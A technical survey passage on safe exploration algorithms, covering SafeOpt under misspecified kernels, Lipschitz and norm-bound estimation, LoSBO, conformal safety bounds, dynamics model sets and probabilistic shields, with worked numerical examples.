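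These failures appeared with only one of the two methods used to generate test functions. None of the functions built by the standard method, adding up kernel-shaped bumps, broke the limit. A wrong length scale can therefore pass a large simulation if the test functions happen to be easy.

They also give a proof that the guarantee holds unchanged when the length scale is too short, because every function in the RKHS at a longer scale is also in the RKHS at a shorter one. But the same function can have a different norm at each scale, as *Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2024) points out. A bump of height 1 and length scale 0.5 has norm 1 under its own kernel but about 1.36 under a kernel with scale 0.2. With d input variables, shortening the scale from θ₀ to θ can multiply the norm by up to (θ₀/θ)^(d/2), so halving it with ten variables could multiply the norm by 32. A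 designer who shortens the length scale to be careful therefore has to raise B as well. The intervals in the experiment were wide enough to hide this problem.

Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt with a length scale four times the true one and a Matérn kernel, which allows rougher functions than a bell-shaped kernel. They report violations in 12.57% of all runs, and in 943 of 10,000 runs on the worst function. These figures can't both be right, because the violation rate on the worst function can't be lower than the average, but both are far above the 1% target. A length scale one fifth of the true one reduced exploration more than the overestimate did. Using a bell-shaped kernel on Matérn functions, with the correct length scale, barely affected performance. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that the length scale matters more than the choice of kernel.

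Designers usually fit the length scale to data by choosing the value that makes the readings most probable. Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, explain that short and long scales often fit a handful of readings about equally well, so fitting can pick one that is much too long. When they tested fitted models on real data with a fixed multiplier, the error exceeded the interval at about 4% of test points for wine quality, over 40% for house prices, and 97% or 98% for data from a robot arm. On the robot arm data, the rate fell to between 1% and 8% when they kept the predictions but computed the uncertainty from more cautious settings, so the fitted settings caused most of the misses.

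Collecting more data does not always correct the error. *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2019) describes a function that is almost a straight line except for one bump. A Gaussian process with a standard kernel models a function as varying at much the same rate everywhere, so readings from the straight part affect its estimate of that rate for the whole range. In the paper's example, the model initially favored short length scales, moved to long ones as data came in, and ended with intervals that missed the true function. The function in the worked example can mislead a model in the same way, because its readings at 0, 1.5 and 3 are identical and the drop starts at 4.

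Another response is to widen the intervals to allow for a wrong kernel. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe prove a bound that holds if the assumed and true kernels differ by at most a known amount for every pair of inputs. When they repeated the test with the overlong length scale, the new intervals contained every function in every run. But the intervals' average width was at least 95. A function of norm 2 always lies between −2 and 2, so an interval of width 4 would have contained it before any measurement.

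### A function outside the assumed class

The true function may also lie outside the RKHS, in which case no value of B is large enough. This happens easily with a bell-shaped kernel, whose RKHS contains only extremely smooth functions. The function in the worked example has a kink at x = 4, so on a continuous range it has no finite norm under such a kernel, even though its Lipschitz constant is 2. On a finite grid of inputs, the norm is always finite, but it may be enormous.

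*Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Bogunovic and Krause, 2021) studies a milder form of this error. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses an input and sees a noisy reward for it. Bogunovic and Krause assume that the true function differs by at most ε at every input from some function whose norm is at most B. With many common kernels, any continuous function satisfies this for any ε above zero if B is large enough, so a designer can make ε smaller by choosing a larger B.

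Each reading then equals the value of the nearby function, plus noise, plus an error of up to ε. Unlike noise, this error does not average out, because it is the same every time the agent tries the same input. Its effect on the prediction follows from two facts. The prediction at x is a weighted sum of the readings, and the weights, taken as a vector, have length at most σ(x)/√λ, where λ is the noise variance that the Gaussian process assumes. The errors in t readings form a vector of length at most ε√t. The prediction can therefore shift by at most the product of the two lengths, and the interval becomes

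μ(x) ± (β + ε√t/√λ) σ(x).

Suppose ε = 0.05 and λ = 0.01. The extra term is 0.5√t, which is 5 after 100 readings, about twice the β of 2.53 in the earlier numerical example. The interval can still shrink, because σ(x) falls as readings accumulate. If the agent measures one input t times, σ(x) there is roughly √(λ/t), so the extra width on each side stays at about ε however many more readings the agent takes.

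This interval contains the nearby function, so a safety rule would have to subtract another ε to cover the true function. In principle, that would give a version of SafeOpt that tolerates a slightly wrong function class, but the designer would have to know ε as well as B.

### Regret when the class is wrong

Bogunovic and Krause use the wider interval to limit regret, which here is the sum, over T rounds, of the gap between the function's maximum and the value at the input chosen. Up to a constant factor, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ it is at most

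B√(γT) + √((γ + ln(1/δ)) γT) + εT√γ.

For a kernel with slowly growing γ, such as the bell-shaped one, the first two terms grow more slowly than T, so their contribution to the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The last term comes from misspecification, and its contribution per round does not shrink. The paper also shows that, in general, no algorithm can avoid regret proportional to εT.

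This left open whether the factor √γ was necessary. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (Maran and Szepesvári, 2026) removes it for a large class of kernels, giving regret of order √(γT) + εT up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm divides the range into regions, splits a region once it holds enough readings, and fits a separate model in each. The extra width then depends on the number of readings in one region instead of the total, so errors in one part of the range do not spread to the rest. The proof assumes that the kernel becomes simpler in a specific sense when restricted to a small region, as Matérn kernels do.

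Ignoring constants, the misspecification term falls from 158 to 50 when γ = 10, ε = 0.05 and T = 1,000. The improvement is larger for Matérn kernels with many input variables, where γ can grow almost as fast as T. The older bound is then useful only if ε is below about 1/√T, which is 0.01 for 10,000 rounds.

### Why low regret does not mean few unsafe actions

These bandit results have no safety constraint, so their algorithms can take risks that a safe explorer could not. Bogunovic and Krause's second algorithm, for the case where ε is unknown, starts with every input as a candidate. It measures whichever candidate is most uncertain, then discards any that look clearly worse than the best. Its confidence intervals don't account for ε, so they may be wrong and may lead it to discard the best input. The proof only needs a nearly optimal input to remain, because a small loss in value adds little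 to regret. A safety proof can't tolerate such errors, because a single wrong interval may lead the algorithm to certify an unsafe input.

In some problems, regret and safety concern different functions. The Mars rover's reward is scientific value and its constraint is slope, so low regret is compatible with any number of attempts at dangerous slopes. In SafeOpt's original setting, where one function provides both, regret does give a weak limit. Suppose the maximum is 3, the threshold is 0, and total regret over 1,000 rounds is 50. Each unsafe action costs more than 3, so there can be at most 16 of them. But the same limit on regret allows very different runs:

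- Every action falls short of the maximum by 0.05, and none is unsafe.
- The agent tries x = 6 twelve times, at a cost of 4 each, and is otherwise optimal.
- The agent takes a single action with value −47 and is otherwise optimal.

The limit on unsafe actions also rises with time, because the misspecification term grows in proportion to T. If regret continued at the same rate for a million rounds, the limit would be more than 16,000 unsafe actions. The regret theorems also omit constant factors, so a designer cannot calculate even this weak limit in advance from the theorems as stated.

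An algorithm can have vanishing average regret and still be dangerous early on. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause's algorithm gradually shortens the length scale, so that the assumed class grows until it contains the true function. Average regret then goes to zero even if the designer never knew the right length scale. Before the class is large enough, however, the intervals may be wrong, and any fixed number of failures in that period has no effect on the average in the limit. Capone and colleagues judge the method unsuitable for safety-critical uses because the uncertainty used to assess risk varies strongly with the length scale. The average also includes later rounds, which a drone wrecked in the third round would never reach, so low regret is a useful guarantee only if the system can recover from errors.

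## Estimating or replacing the smoothness bound

If an agent estimates L as the steepest slope between any two of its readings, it gets only a lower bound. No finite set of readings can rule out a larger L, because a function can pass through all of them and still have a deep, narrow pit between two of them.

In the worked example, the function stays at 3 up to x = 4, so every slope the agent measures before then is zero. Doubling the estimate for safety still gives zero. With L = 0, a single reading of 3 certifies every input as safe, including the unsafe ones starting at x = 6. The estimate also looks most reliable just before the drop, when the agent has the most readings and they all agree.

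Small steps would help in this case, because an agent that moved 0.5 at a time would read 3 at x = 4 and 2 at x = 4.5, and so discover the slope while it was still safe. But if the function dropped from 3 at x = 4 to −1 at x = 4.5, the agent would not discover the slope until it was already unsafe. Small steps protect the agent only if the slope cannot change too quickly, which is another smoothness assumption.

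### Estimating L when mistakes are affordable

Bubeck, Stoltz and Yu (2011), in *Lipschitz Bandits without the Lipschitz Constant*, make an assumption of this kind. They study a bandit problem with no safety constraint, where L is unknown but the function's second derivatives never exceed some number M. Their algorithm divides each axis into m equal bins, samples every bin several times and compares the averages of neighbouring bins. Without noise, the steepest slope it finds this way lies between L − 7M/m and L. This guarantee depends on M, because without a curvature limit a steep stretch could be short enough to fit inside one bin and go undetected. The algorithm then adds an allowance for noise and uses the result to decide how finely to divide the range for an ordinary bandit algorithm. Its regret grows with T and L at the best possible rate, the same as if L were known. *Coordinating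 the Unknown Lipschitz Constant in Multiplayer Bandits* (2026), an extension to several cooperating agents, also estimates L from a uniform grid.

This method starts by sampling the whole range, including the dangerous parts, so a safe explorer cannot use it. Fiedler and colleagues likewise reject estimates of L when safety requirements are strict, because the readings used in the estimate would already have to be safe.

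The regret proof also tolerates errors that would be disastrous for safety. It requires only that the estimate of L be at least an eighth of the true value. In the worked example, the estimate could be as low as 0.25, and a reading of 3 would then certify everything within 12 units. Even this accuracy requires at least 8M/L bins along each axis. If L = 2 and M = 4, that is 16 bins per axis, or about a million bins for five input variables.

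A designer who knew M could use it directly to work out which points are safe. Suppose M = 4 and an agent knows that at x = 3 the function's value is 3 and its slope is 0. The function can then fall by at most 2s² over a distance s, so everything within 1.22 units is safe. But this requires knowing M instead of L, and readings from the safe region cannot rule out a larger M either.

### Why confidence intervals cannot adapt

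More data does not solve the problem even at inputs the agent can measure freely. Low (1997), in *On Nonparametric Confidence Intervals*, proves that if a confidence interval for a function's value at one point has the promised coverage for every function within a slope limit, its expected length shrinks no faster than n^(−1/3) with n readings, even when the true function is far smoother than the limit allows. For example, a designer who requires coverage for all slopes up to 10 cannot get a faster rate if the function turns out to be much flatter. Low proves this for probability density estimation and notes that the same analysis applies to noisy readings of a function.

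To see why, compare a flat function with one that has a small bump of height a at the point of interest, with sides of slope 10. The bump is a/5 wide, so if n readings are spread evenly over a range of length 1, about na/5 of them will land on it. Detecting a bump of height a in noise of size σ takes roughly (σ/a)² readings, so the bump goes unnoticed if a³ is below about 5σ²/n. With 1,000 readings and σ = 0.1, a bump 0.037 high can go unnoticed. An honest interval has to include both the flat value and the top of the bump, since either could be the truth. If the designer had known that the function was flat, averaging the readings would have given an error of about 0.003.

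Estimates of a function can adapt to unknown smoothness and come close to the best possible accuracy, but proving how accurate they are is harder. Genovese and Wasserman show that if a confidence band has to cover the whole function over the same wide range of smoothness levels, its width does not shrink at all as data accumulate. SafeOpt uses the lower end of a confidence interval to certify that an input is safe, so it cannot rely on a good estimate whose accuracy is unknown. Genovese and Wasserman respond by weakening the definition of coverage, so that the band has to cover only a simplified surrogate for the function. That is reasonable for a scientist who wants the main features of a curve, but the surrogate could leave out a dip to unsafe values that a safe explorer needs to avoid.

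### Conditions that restore adaptation

Bandit researchers met a similar barrier when they allowed the type of smoothness to vary as well as L. A function is Hölder continuous with exponent s if its values at any two points differ by at most L·d^s, where d is the distance between the points. An exponent of 1 gives the Lipschitz condition, and a smaller exponent allows sharper changes. With L = 2, the values at two points 0.01 apart can differ by 0.02 if s = 1, but by 0.2 if s = 0.5.

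Locatelli and Carpentier (2018), in *Adaptivity to Smoothness in X-armed bandits*, prove that no strategy achieves the best possible cumulative regret for every smoothness exponent without knowing which one applies. Hadiji (2019), in *Polynomial Cost of Adaptation for X-Armed Bandits*, finds that the penalty for not knowing the exponent grows as a power of the number of rounds, T, whereas in many other statistical problems it is only a logarithmic factor. *Smoothness-Adaptive Contextual Bandits* (2019) gives an example for agents that see some information about the situation before each choice. A policy that knows the smoothness can keep regret to the order of T^0.5, but one that performs optimally on a smoother class of functions has regret of at least order T^0.618 on the rougher class. Ignoring constants, that is about 1,000 against 5,100 over a million rounds.

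The penalty depends on what counts as a loss. Locatelli (2021) explains in *On Adaptivity in Active Sequential Learning* that a strategy can adapt almost perfectly if only the input it recommends at the end matters. It cannot do so if every action counts, as in safe exploration.

Several extra conditions make adaptation possible again, but they help a safe explorer much less than they help a statistician:

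- **Separation.** Hoffmann and Nickl (2011), in *On Adaptive Inference and Confidence Bands*, show that adaptive bands are impossible even if there are only two candidate levels of smoothness. They become possible if every function in the rougher class is clearly distinguishable from the smoother ones, and Hoffmann and Nickl prove that some such condition is necessary. It excludes the flat function with a small bump by assumption.
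- **Self-similarity.** A self-similar function is about as rough at coarse scales as its smoothness class allows at fine scales, so coarse measurements reveal the exponent. *Nonparametric Bandits with Single-Index Rewards* (2025) uses this condition to get close to the best possible regret with an unknown exponent. Locatelli calls a version of it "rather unnatural", because it came from the needs of a proof. That version also permits constant functions, and a constant function is exactly what an agent confined to x ≤ 4 appears to be measuring.
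- **Monotonicity.** Low notes that intervals can adapt to an unknown exponent of at most 1 if the function only ever rises or only ever falls. If a drug's side effects always get worse with the dose, one safe reading certifies every lower dose. But it tells the doctor nothing about how much worse the next higher dose will be.

The first two conditions describe the function over its whole range, and the statistical results assume data from all of it. A safe explorer has data only from the part it has already certified, so it would also have to assume that the rest of the range behaves the same way.

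### Dropping the norm bound

Since data cannot supply the missing bound, a designer can try to choose an assumption that is easier to judge. Fiedler and colleagues take this approach in Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), which needs no bound on the RKHS norm. It assumes a known L and a known limit E on the size of the measurement noise. After a reading y at x, it certifies a new input x′ if

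y − E − L · distance(x, x′) ≥ h.

The proof is short. The noise is at most E, so f(x) is at least y − E. By the Lipschitz assumption, f(x′) is at least f(x) − L · distance(x, x′), and therefore at least h. By induction from the seed set, every input that LoSBO tries is safe. If L, E and the seed set are right, this guarantee holds with certainty rather than with probability 1 − δ.

LoSBO uses the Gaussian process only to choose which certified input to try next. A wrong kernel, length scale or β can make the search inefficient but cannot make it unsafe, so the designer can tune all three during the run. Fiedler and colleagues ran LoSBO with β = 2, the value at which SafeOpt violated the constraint in more than a quarter of runs on one function. On the same 100 functions, LoSBO had no violations in a million runs. It failed to start exploring in 0.018% of them, compared with 30.4% for SafeOpt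 with the correct norm. Its final performance was 90.9%, compared with 82.5% for SafeOpt.

These runs show how much SafeOpt loses by using the same intervals for safety and for search. They do not test LoSBO's assumptions, because the noise had a fixed limit and Fiedler and colleagues set L 10% above the steepest slope they found in the true function. With L = 1 in the worked example, LoSBO would certify the unsafe input x = 6 from a reading of 3 at x = 4, even after subtracting a noise limit of 0.5.

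The noise limit can fail too. Normally distributed noise has no upper limit, so a designer has to pick a value that it will rarely exceed. With E at three standard deviations, the chance that a single reading is too high by more than E is about 0.13%, but the chance of at least one such reading in 1,000 is 74%. With E at five standard deviations, the chance over 1,000 readings falls to about 0.03%. A larger E therefore makes these errors much rarer with little downside, if the noise is normal and small compared with the safety margin. Fiedler and colleagues also recommend a larger E because noise at a barely safe input can push a reading below h and trigger an unnecessary emergency stop. Setting E to twice the noise limit prevents these false alarms.

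Unlike SafeOpt, LoSBO also has no proof that it will eventually find a nearly optimal input within the reachable region. Fiedler and colleagues suspect it could fail to explore properly in some contrived cases, though they never saw this happen.

### Is L easier to know than the norm?

The case for LoSBO depends on whether designers can find a valid L. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* suggests deriving one from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. Engineers can at least debate how fast a robot's performance might change as they adjust a parameter, but nobody knows how to turn that knowledge into an RKHS norm. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues reply that L and the noise limit are also unknown in practice, and that estimating L is about as hard as estimating the norm.

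They also describe a system for which a valid L would be useless. Its distance from the target is multiplied at every step by a constant a, which is the setting to tune. If the system starts at distance 1, then after 100,000 steps it is within 0.0001 of the target with a = 0.9999, but about 22,000 away with a = 1.0001. If performance is measured by this distance, a valid L has to exceed 100 million per unit of a, and an agent with that L could hardly move from its seed. Controllers often become unstable abruptly like this, so functions tend to be steepest just where they become unsafe.

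Fiedler and colleagues have the better argument about what a designer can interpret. Whether a valid L will be small enough to be useful depends on the machine. But their proof still works if the designer replaces L · distance with any known, increasing function of distance that starts at zero.

### Estimating the norm from random functions

Tokmak and colleagues keep the norm bound B, but they compute it from data in each round instead of requiring the designer to specify it.

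1. Generate m random functions that agree with all the readings so far, up to noise, and vary at random elsewhere. The experiments use 1,000.
2. Calculate the RKHS norm of each one and sort the norms.
3. Discard some of the largest norms as outliers and set B to the largest that remains.
4. If a neural network trained on artificial functions predicts a higher norm, use its prediction instead. This step only adds caution, and the proof does not rely on it.

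γ and κ determine how many norms the algorithm may discard. With γ = 0.1 and κ = 0.01, it may discard about 78 out of 1,000. If a random function's norm had more than a 10% chance of exceeding B, more than 100 of the 1,000 norms would exceed B on average, and 78 or fewer would exceed it less than 1% of the time.

Under the theorem, with confidence at least 1 − κ, every trial is safe with probability at least (1 − γ)(1 − δ). The confidence refers to the draw of random functions, γ to the chance that B is too low, and δ to the measurement noise. With γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the guaranteed probability of safety is 0.9 × 0.99, or 89.1%. This is much weaker than SafeOpt's guarantee of 99% with the same δ, but it accounts for the chance that B is too low, which SafeOpt's does not.

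The allowance depends on a new assumption that the true function's norm is a random draw from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that the true function is fixed and that nobody can sample from the process that produced it. They describe their approach as essentially Bayesian, with the random functions acting as a prior. In their experiments, each random function is a weighted sum of around 500 kernel-shaped bumps. The bumps have random centres, and their weights lie between −1 and 1 except where the readings determine them.

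In the worked example, all the random functions would pass close to the readings of 3 at x = 0, 1.5 and 3. Their shape beyond x = 4 depends on the distribution the designer chose for the remaining weights. If few of them fall steeply there, B will be too low, and the readings will not correct it. In the proof, the algorithm also keeps the smaller of its new and previous values of B, so an estimate that is too low can never increase.

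### Tests of the estimated norm

Tokmak and colleagues first tested the estimate on 200 artificial functions with norms between 1 and 10. It was too low for two of them, well within the 10% that γ allows. But they built the test functions from kernel-shaped bumps with random weights, much like the random functions in the algorithm, so the assumption was close to true by design.

They then ran the full algorithm on the toy function, which has norm 5 and on which SafeOpt had been unsafe with B = 1 and too cautious with B = 25. The new algorithm found the best input without a violation.

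A harder test used six simulated machines, including a lunar lander and a four-legged "ant". Tokmak and colleagues trained a policy for each one, changed the environment, for instance by adding wind, and let the algorithm learn a constant correction to the policy's actions. The algorithm improved the reward in all six environments without trying anything unsafe. SafeOpt often violated the constraint with a low B, sometimes crashing the lander, and mostly explored very little or stopped early with a high B. These environments are better evidence than the artificial functions because they weren't generated from the algorithm's own prior.

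Some of this success came from also estimating separate norms within small cubes around each reading. A function may be much smoother near the safe inputs than overall, so these local estimates let the algorithm explore less cautiously and use a finer grid of candidate inputs, which matters most for machines with many controls. SafeOpt barely explored on the two machines with the most controls, even with a low B, because its grid was too coarse.

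Finally, they tuned two settings of the controller for a real Furuta pendulum, which balances upright on a rotating arm. The algorithm improved the controller substantially over 30 rounds, all of them safe. This shows that the method is practical but is weak evidence for a low failure rate, because even if each round had an independent 5% chance of failure, all 30 would be safe 21% of the time.

### Learning the prior from earlier tasks

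Real functions from earlier tasks are a more natural comparison than randomly generated ones. In 2022, Rothfuss and colleagues proposed learning the Gaussian process's prior from data on similar tasks, and choosing among possible priors by checking whether each prior's intervals contain the values observed in those tasks. A manufacturer that has tuned many machines of the same type could use the records from those machines to set the prior for the next one.

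This replaces a guess about smoothness with the assumption that the new task resembles the old ones. For example, suppose the manufacturer knows the true L for each of n earlier machines, and the new machine's L is equally likely to rank anywhere among them. The chance that the new L is higher than all the others is at most 1/(n + 1). That is 5% with 19 earlier machines, and reducing it to 1% requires 99 machines. Taking more readings on each machine does not lower this chance, because each machine is only one example of how steep such functions can be.

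The manufacturer also has to know how steep the earlier functions were near and beyond the edge of safety. If its engineers tuned every earlier machine cautiously, their records may contain only the flat part of each function, and the learned prior will then underestimate the steepness, as the agent that estimated L = 0 did. Simulations or destructive tests can supply the missing data. The calculation no longer applies if the new machine differs systematically from the old ones, for example because it carries a heavier load.

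### Accepting a chosen rate of violations

Online conformal methods don't assume smoothness, but they allow some violations. They adjust the intervals after each trial according to whether it was safe. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, by Zhang, Park and Simeone, applies this to SafeOpt. The designer chooses an acceptable violation rate α, which must be greater than zero, and the guarantee holds whatever the shape of the constraint function.

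A simplified version shows how this is possible. Suppose the agent learns after each trial whether it was unsafe. After an unsafe trial, it raises the interval multiplier β by η(1 − α), where η controls the size of the adjustments. After a safe trial, it lowers β by ηα. Whenever β exceeds some limit β_max, it tries only inputs from the seed set. If V of the first T trials are unsafe, the adjustments add up to

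β_end − β_start = η(V − αT).

Since β can never rise above β_max + η, it follows that

V ≤ αT + 1 + (β_max − β_start)/η.

With α = 0.05, β_start = 2, β_max = 10 and η = 2, at most 55 of the first 1,000 trials can be unsafe. This limit follows from counting unsafe trials alone, so it holds for any function, however rough. A poor Gaussian process only makes the agent less efficient, by sending it back to the seed set more often.

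The proof still needs the seed set to be safe, because otherwise retreating to it would not stop the violations. It also needs reliable feedback about which trials were unsafe. If the readings are noisy, the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability. Most importantly, the agent has to survive its violations, because it widens its intervals only after one has happened. Even with α = 0, the same formula would allow five violations. With α = 0.05, the first five trials could all be unsafe, and the bound does not limit how severe the violations are. An agent that adjusts painful but harmless stimulation could work within such a limit if the patient agreed to it, but a rover that tips over on its first violation would have no later trials in which to use its wider intervals.

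## When the model of the dynamics is wrong

A rover with an accurate map of the safe squares can still drive into a crater if it wrongly predicts where an action will take it. The environment's dynamics determine the next state, or the probability of each possible next state, after an action. Designers rarely know the dynamics exactly, so many safe exploration methods use a set of possible dynamics and take only actions that would be safe under all of them.

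This works if the set is well-calibrated, meaning it contains the true dynamics. With noisy data, a designer can usually claim this only with some probability, such as 95%. Yang and colleagues describe two ways to build the set. A designer who knows the equations of motion but not the mass or friction can use a range of values for each. Otherwise, the designer can fit a statistical model to earlier data and use its confidence intervals. Bayesian methods derive a similar set from a posterior distribution, so any error in the prior carries over to the set.

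### One round of safe expansion

Yang and colleagues' method alternates between enlarging the feasible zone, where the agent can act forever without breaking the constraint, and shrinking the model set. Each round has three steps:

1. Compute the largest feasible zone that the current model set supports.
2. Explore that zone. The environment is deterministic, so one trial of an action reveals its true next state, and the method discards every other next state for that state and action.
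3. Outside the zone, discard any next state that would require the dynamics to change faster than the Lipschitz constant L allows.

Suppose a rover is 2.8 metres from a cliff, can run its motor for 1, 2 or 3 seconds, and can always back away from the edge afterwards. It actually moves 1 metre per second, but the initial model set only narrows its speed to between 0 and 2 metres per second. A 1-second run is in the zone because it takes the rover at most 2 metres, but a 2-second run is not, because it might take the rover 4 metres.

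The rover tries the 1-second run and moves 1 metre. If L is 1.5 metres per second, a 2-second run can take it at most 2.5 metres, so the zone expands to include that run. The rover tries it and moves 2 metres. A 3-second run could take it as far as 3.5 metres, so the zone correctly stops growing.

With L = 2.5, the 2-second run might take the rover 3.5 metres, so the zone never grows beyond the 1-second run. With L = 0.5, which is below the true value of 1, the method concludes from the first trial that a 3-second run covers at most 2 metres, so it adds that run to the zone and the rover can drive off the cliff. The initial set contained the truth, but the method discarded it because L was too low.

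Yang and colleagues tested the method on three simulated systems, including a pendulum and a unicycle avoiding an obstacle, and report no constraint violations. The simplest system has a position and a velocity, and its true Lipschitz constant is 1.73. With L set to that value, the method found all of the largest possible feasible zone in 8 rounds. With L = 1.90 it took 10 rounds, and with L = 2.00, an overestimate of about 16%, it stalled after finding 1.08% of the zone. Yang and colleagues built the initial sets around the true next states, so they did not test what happens when a set excludes the true next state.

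### When the set leaves out the truth

Yang and colleagues also give a condition under which a miscalibrated set is still safe. They assign each state-action pair a danger score of γᴺ, where γ is below 1 and N is the fewest steps in which the constraint could be broken, even if the agent acts as safely as it can after that action. With γ = 0.9, a pair that could lead to a violation in 3 steps scores 0.73, and one that could do so in 20 steps scores 0.12. Pairs that can never lead to a violation score zero and form the feasible zone. A state's score is the lowest score among its actions.

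The condition is that, for every pair, the true next state scores no higher than the most dangerous next state in the set. Inside the feasible zone, every next state in the set scores zero, so the true next state must also score zero. The agent therefore has an action that keeps it in the zone, and the same argument applies at every later step.

The model set can thus be wrong about where the rover will go, as long as it doesn't underestimate the danger. Suppose the set predicts that an action will move the rover between 1 and 2 metres, but the rover moves 2.2 metres. This error is harmless on an open plain but fatal if the rover is heading towards a cliff 2.1 metres away.

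A designer can't check the condition in advance, because the true next state is unknown until the agent acts. The example with L = 0.5 shows that a set that meets the condition at first can stop meeting it as the method discards next states. Yang and colleagues offer the condition as a practical consideration and do not test it.

### How small errors add up

When outcomes are random, a model can be slightly wrong at every step. Suppose it estimates a 0.1% chance of entering an unsafe state at each step, when the true chance is 0.3%. Over 500 steps, the model predicts a 39% chance of entering one, but the true chance is 78%.

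*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows how far such errors can accumulate. The error at each step is measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the real environment assign to any event. If this distance is at most ε in every state under a fixed policy, at least a fraction 1 − ε of the overlap between the predicted and true state distributions survives each step. The two distributions start out identical, so after T steps their overlap is at least (1 − ε)ᵀ.

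To apply this to safety, treat an unsafe state as one that the agent never leaves. The predicted and true chances of entering an unsafe state within T steps then differ by at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ,

which is never more than εT. In the example above, ε is 0.002 and T is 500, so the limit is 63 percentage points, compared with an actual gap of 38. The gap reaches the limit when the model says that failure is impossible and the true chance of failure is ε per step. Lobel and Parr use an example of this kind to prove that their bound cannot be improved.

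Their main result concerns discounted reward, where each later step counts for less by a constant factor. The standard bound, known as the simulation lemma, effectively adds a new share of misplaced probability at every step, so the total can exceed 100%. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ε = 0.02, it limits the error to 198% of the highest possible reward, which rules nothing out. Lobel and Parr's bound is 66%. An agent that chooses its policy by planning in the wrong model can lose up to twice the bound, because it may overrate the policy it chooses and underrate the best one. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) infers from this work that further progress must come from changing how models are trained, since a tighter analysis is no longer possible.

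Under these results, ε must be very small for long runs. To keep the gap below 1 percentage point over 500 steps, ε must be at most about 0.00002. Even for one action in one state, a designer would need about 150,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the chance of failure is that low.

### Shields that know the probabilities

A shield blocks or replaces actions judged unsafe under a model of the environment. The classical version blocks any action that could eventually lead to a bad state, however small the chance. It requires a model of which transitions are possible, but not of how likely they are. In many environments nearly every action carries some risk, so researchers developed probabilistic shields, which allow actions whose risk is low enough.

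*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) shows that standard probabilistic shields don't keep the overall risk below the intended limit, even when the model is exactly right. These shields evaluate each action separately, by how much it raises the risk above the lowest achievable from the current state.

In one example, an agent passes through two states where it can take a risky action or a safe one, and then faces an unavoidable 10% risk. Each risky action adds a 10% chance of failure. If the limit on total risk is 20%, the agent can take one risky action, for a total risk of 19%, but not both, which would bring it to 27.1%. A shield that allows an action if it no more than doubles the lowest achievable risk would allow both.

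Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield can enforce a limit strictly between 0 and 100% in every environment while allowing every policy that respects the limit. Suppose a coin toss sends the rover into one of two canyons, each with a shortcut that is certain to destroy it, and the limit is 50%. A policy is within the limit if it takes the shortcut in at most one canyon. When the rover is in one canyon, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the other, so it must either block some acceptable policies or allow an unacceptable one.

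The new shields start by allowing only the safest actions. They then go through a log of past behaviour and allow each further choice only if the worst policy the shield would permit still respects the limit. In one test, an agent had to serve as many requests as possible before its battery ran out. A greedy agent failed 47.9% of the time without a shield. A standard probabilistic shield left this figure unchanged whether the limit was 1%, 5% or 20%. The new shields reduced it to 1.0%, 5.0% and 9.7% at those limits, while allowing between 79% and 91% of the agent's choices. The standard shield stayed within the limit in some other tests, but it does not guarantee this. The new shields do, provided the designer knows every transition probability.

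### Shields that learn the probabilities

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces known probabilities with intervals estimated from samples. The intervals are "probably approximately correct", which here means that, with a chosen confidence such as 95%, all of them contain the true probabilities. The shield assumes the worst probabilities within the intervals.

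The shield also tracks a risk budget. Before each action, the agent divides its remaining budget among the possible next states, and the shield checks that the worst-case average of these shares does not exceed the remaining budget. In Heck and colleagues' example with a 20% limit, taking the first risky action leaves a budget of about 11% for the second state. The second risky action needs 19%, so the shield blocks it. If the agent takes a safe action first, it keeps the full 20% and may take the risk later.

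Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that this shield allows only safe policies and, under mild conditions, comes arbitrarily close to allowing all of them. This is compatible with Heck and colleagues' impossibility result because the agent commits to a division of risk in advance. The rover would have to assign its risk budget to one of the canyons before the coin toss.

The shield still needs a finite set of states that capture everything relevant to safety. The designer must also either specify which transitions are possible or assume a minimum probability for every transition that exists, because no number of samples can prove that a transition never happens. Suppose the designer sets this minimum at 1%, but an action has a 0.1% chance of sending the rover into a crater. There is a 14% chance that 2,000 samples of that action would include no fall into the crater, and the shield could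 then treat the fall as impossible.

In experiments on media streaming, a grid world with bombs and the game Pacman, the robust shields met the required safety level. Shields built from simple estimates of the probabilities earned good rewards but often fell below that level when there were few samples. With too little data, the robust method sometimes could not produce a shield. The evidence for the safety level is limited because each evaluation used 15 episodes. An agent that failed in 5% of episodes would complete 15 without a failure 46% of the time.

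The samples came from a simulator, where the researchers could try every action in every state without harm. The dangerous part of exploration therefore happens in the simulator, and the guarantee does not cover differences between the simulator and the real environment.

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, study the harder case where the agent has to collect data while a shield keeps it safe. They assume the agent knows the states and the possible transitions, and the environment does not change. The shield starts cautious, and the algorithm recomputes it every 1,000 episodes. By default, the shield allows an action if the agent can then stay safe for 100 steps with at least 95% probability under the worst plausible model. If no action qualifies, it allows the safest action and any that are nearly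 as safe.

This approach does not guarantee safety during training, because at each step the agent has a 5% chance of picking an action at random without consulting the shield. Over 100 steps, it is 99.4% likely to do so at least once. Brorholt and colleagues found that without these random actions, the agent often stopped exploring once it had one permitted route. Their estimates treat each state and action separately, with no continuity assumption to link them, so data from permitted actions can't be used to learn about blocked ones.

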